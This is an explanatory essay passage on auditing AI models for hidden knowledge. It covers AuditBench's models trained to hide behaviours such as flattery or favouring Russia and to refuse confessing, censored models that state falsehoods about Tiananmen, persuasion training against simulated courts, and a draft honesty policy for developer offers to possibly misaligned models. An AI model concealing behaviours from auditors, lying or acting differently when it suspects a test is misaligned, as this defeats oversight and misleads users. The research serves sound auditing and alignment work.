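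The best methods didn't require looking inside the model, but some needed more control over the conversation than an ordinary chat window provides. Users of a closed model can try those methods only if the company gives them that control.

These models also gave clues to what they knew in normal conversation, because they acted on it. A model that thinks the user is a woman will give different advice on some health questions, whatever it says when asked about her gender. The British had the same problem whenever they acted on a decoded Enigma message, since doing so could reveal that they had broken the code.

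*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on a wider range of secrets. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Some models flattered every user, some quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic.

The auditor was another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. The researchers counted an investigation as successful if any of the ten guesses was right.

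| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only, all models | 35.5% |
| With the most useful extra tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Average over all sets of tools, easiest type of model | 51.3% |
| Average over all sets of tools, hardest type of model | 22.2% |

The training method determined which types were easiest and hardest. The researchers taught the easiest models from documents describing the hidden behaviour. They taught the hardest from examples of it and also penalised them for confessing. On the hardest models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation, and most tools lowered it.

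An auditor with one correct guess among ten doesn't know which one is right, so these rates overstate how often it could have reported the secret with confidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that auditors often had the right evidence but misread it. Some had summaries describing a model that grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and mistook this for flattery.

The auditor rarely discovered the models' special treatment of Anthropic's staff by conversation alone. Once it had a tool whose output suggested posing as a staff member, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another. This policy is exploitable because it stays hidden only while the asker doesn't know which question to try.

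A failed audit may also mean that there was little to find, so anyone measuring how well a model hides a behaviour should first confirm that the model has it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models against Qwen3-14B, the base model of the smaller set. Only seven showed their supposed behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. This doesn't overturn AuditBench's main results, which come from larger models that all showed their behaviours more strongly than the same model without the added training.

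### When the model lies

Researchers deliberately put the secrets into all of these models, which may make the secrets easier to find than ones that arise in other ways. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead studied models from Chinese companies that censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. When asked about these topics, the models sometimes refuse or change the subject, and often state falsehoods. They occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the information.

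The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions, ten times each, and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts they had checked. Several methods made the answers more truthful, and the best also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. No method eliminated all the false answers.

It is harder to get a secret out of a model that lies than out of one that refuses to answer. Suppose two models each tell the truth in one of every 20 attempts on average, and the rest of the time the first refuses and the second lies. Someone who asks the first model 60 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer, and can recognise it because the rest are refusals. The second model gives 60 answers, of which about 57 are false. If the false answers agree, someone who goes by the majority will believe the lie.

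Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that drew a mixture of truth and falsehood over ones the models always refused, partly because they expected an existing method to largely remove plain refusals. They did not test this expectation, but the arithmetic supports it.

In the database proofs, refusing and lying could both satisfy the same guarantee of confidentiality because the censor never revealed a secret by mistake. These models sometimes do, and the true answer is then harder to pick out among lies than among refusals. Lying has less of an advantage if the asker can detect lies. When the researchers asked a censored model to judge its own answers, it identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did.

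A student asking about Tiananmen Square knows to look elsewhere if the model refuses to answer, but may stop looking if it confidently gives a false answer. The researchers could score the answers only because they already had the facts.

### Training for the audience a model will meet

Models can also be the ones choosing what to reveal, and their developers then have to decide what sort of asker to prepare them for. The example of the prosecutor who designed her own test shows what can go wrong. She assumed the judge would update by Bayes' rule, and she got 60 convictions out of 100 by designing the test to produce a group of defendants who were each 50% likely to be guilty.

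Now suppose that the judge is cautious and moves only halfway from his starting belief to the one that Bayes' rule recommends. If he started at 30% and should now be at ν, he ends up at

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5ν

For the prosecutor's group, ν is 0.5, so the cautious judge puts the chance of guilt at 40% and acquits everybody. To raise his estimate to 50%, the prosecutor needs a group in which 70% are guilty, and that group can include at most 0.3/0.7, or 43%, of the defendants. A test designed for the cautious judge gets 43 convictions per 100 defendants from either kind of judge, while the original test gets 60 from an ideal judge and none from a cautious one. The safer test gets more convictions on average once more than about 29% of judges are cautious.

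Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with small language models in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. They used transcripts from 1674 to 1913 from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. A small model played the prosecution and presented the evidence over three rounds. Another model, GPT-5-mini, played the court and started with a 50% belief that the defendant was guilty.

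The researchers trained one version of each small model against courts told to follow Bayes' rule, and another against a mixture of courts, some of which clung to their first impressions, overreacted to evidence or preferred evidence that made a good story. The table shows how far each model raised the court's belief in guilt, out of a possible 0.5. Each cell gives the result of training on Bayesian courts only, then the result of training on the mixture.

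| Small model | Tested on varied courts | Tested on ideal reasoners | Tested on courts fitted to real verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.406, 0.455 | 0.454, 0.491 | 0.257, 0.440 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.397, 0.443 | 0.431, 0.493 | 0.204, 0.344 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.445, 0.456 | 0.500, 0.476 | 0.419, 0.390 |

The mixed training produced gains of 2.5% to 12% against varied courts. Llama and Qwen also did better against ideal reasoners, so they faced no trade-off. Varied practice may simply have taught them to present evidence better.

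Mixed training did involve a trade-off for Mistral, which scored 0.024 worse against ideal reasoners but 0.136 better against courts that resisted changing their minds. If all courts were one of these two kinds, mixed training would be better overall when more than about 15% of them resisted. This threshold is rough because the score used to calculate the 0.136 improvement has a margin of error of about 0.1.

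The last column shows results for the audience closest to the one an actual prosecutor would have faced. Cheng and colleagues estimated how the courts in 446 sessions had weighed evidence, and had GPT-5-mini imitate them. Llama and Qwen gained far more with this audience than with the artificial mixture, but Mistral did worse. Preparing a model for many kinds of people therefore doesn't necessarily prepare it for the people it will meet, so a developer has to find out who they are.

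GPT-5-mini played every court in these tests, so nobody has shown that the trained models would persuade people better. In a separate check, most of the larger models matched about 67% to 80% of real verdicts when the researchers gave them the fitted formulas, but GPT-5-mini wasn't among them. The court saw all the evidence by the end of each game, so the models were learning how to present information. A lawyer who could leave some of it out would have more ways to sway the court. The courts also didn't know how the prosecution had learned to choose its presentation, so the study measures the gain from tailoring a presentation to an audience but not the loss if the audience finds out.

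### When the model is the asker

Developers also withhold information from their models. They test models in invented situations, and these tests work best if the model can't tell them from real use. A model that has learned this has reason to doubt anything its developer tells it, including an honest offer. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes a way for a developer to make its statements believable when it matters. The developer is now the holder, who knows whether a statement is sincere, and the model is the asker, which may have read the developer's rule during training.

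Forethought has in mind statements that offer a trade. If a model turned out to have goals its developer hadn't intended, the developer might want to offer it something in return for help. Both might gain, but only if the model believed the offer.

Under the draft, the developer reserves a special pair of markers and promises not to intentionally deceive a model in any text between them. Only a few designated staff may use the markers, and only when much depends on the model's trust. The developer filters them out of everyone else's messages, logs each use and publishes a quarterly compliance report. It teaches its models what the markers mean, and that their absence isn't a sign of deception.

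Most holders want sincere and insincere cases to look alike, but a developer making a real offer needs the model to be able to tell them apart. Suppose a model encounters 999 false offers in tests for every real one. If real and false offers look the same, the model should give each offer a 0.1% chance of being real. If every real offer carries the markers and only one false offer in 10,000 does, an offer with the markers has about a 91% chance of being real. The protection depends on keeping forgeries rare, which is why so much of the draft deals with who can use the markers.

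The policy resembles Yudkowsky's meta-honesty, since the developer may deceive a model in tests but must be truthful about when it does so. It also partly follows Kerckhoffs, since the draft requires the company to publish the policy but lets it keep the markers secret. Publishing the markers would give models more evidence that the policy was real, but would also make it easier for users to try to forge the markers.

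One objection to the honesty policy is that it limits useful testing. Researchers learn how a model behaves by putting it in strange situations, including ones where it doesn't know that it is an AI or thinks that a reckless company built it. Some of the most informative tests involve a false offer, because accepting may reveal that the model wants something its developer doesn't know about. If a model always had the honesty policy in mind, it might also suspect that a test scenario wasn't real and behave differently.

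Forethought's reply is to restrict only some combinations of false statement and model:

| What the developer tells the model | Model that understands the policy | Model that doesn't know the policy |
|---|---|---|
| An invented test situation, without the markers | allowed | allowed |
| A false offer of cooperation, without the markers | allowed | forbidden |
| A false statement between the markers | forbidden | forbidden |

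A model that understands the policy can discount offers made without the markers, so a false unmarked offer doesn't undermine its trust in a real, marked one. A model that doesn't know the policy can't make this distinction, so the developer must not make it any false offers. Models that have to withstand any possible input are an exception. The developer may test them even with false statements between the markers, but must train them not to take the markers as a sign that a statement is true. If the policy interferes with outside researchers' work, the developer should give them a different version of the model.

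This answers much of the objection, but researchers can no longer see how an unsuspecting model responds to a false offer from its developer. They can still make such an offer to a model that knows the policy, but its response may show only that it noticed the missing markers. Forethought accepts this limitation because a model that learns of many false offers has less reason to believe a true one. Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on how often developers will need to make sincere offers, and nobody yet has much evidence about that.

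The model must also believe that the policy is genuine, even though its developer chose almost everything it has read. Forethought proposes that the company adopt the policy early and leave a public record. The company would include its internal discussions in the training data where practical, and would not filter out reports of its own violations. A dishonest company could fake all of this, but Forethought thinks that advanced models, which don't exist yet, may be able to tell real discussions from invented ones, or may think it unlikely that a company would go to the trouble.

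Under the draft, the company would also keep the weights of the models it has deployed and records of the situations in which it deceived them, so that it could later compensate a model harmed by trusting a false offer. Forethought wrote the policy in a few days for an imaginary company, and left open which promises would be binding and how the company could change the rest. A real company would have to settle both before a model had much reason to rely on the policy.
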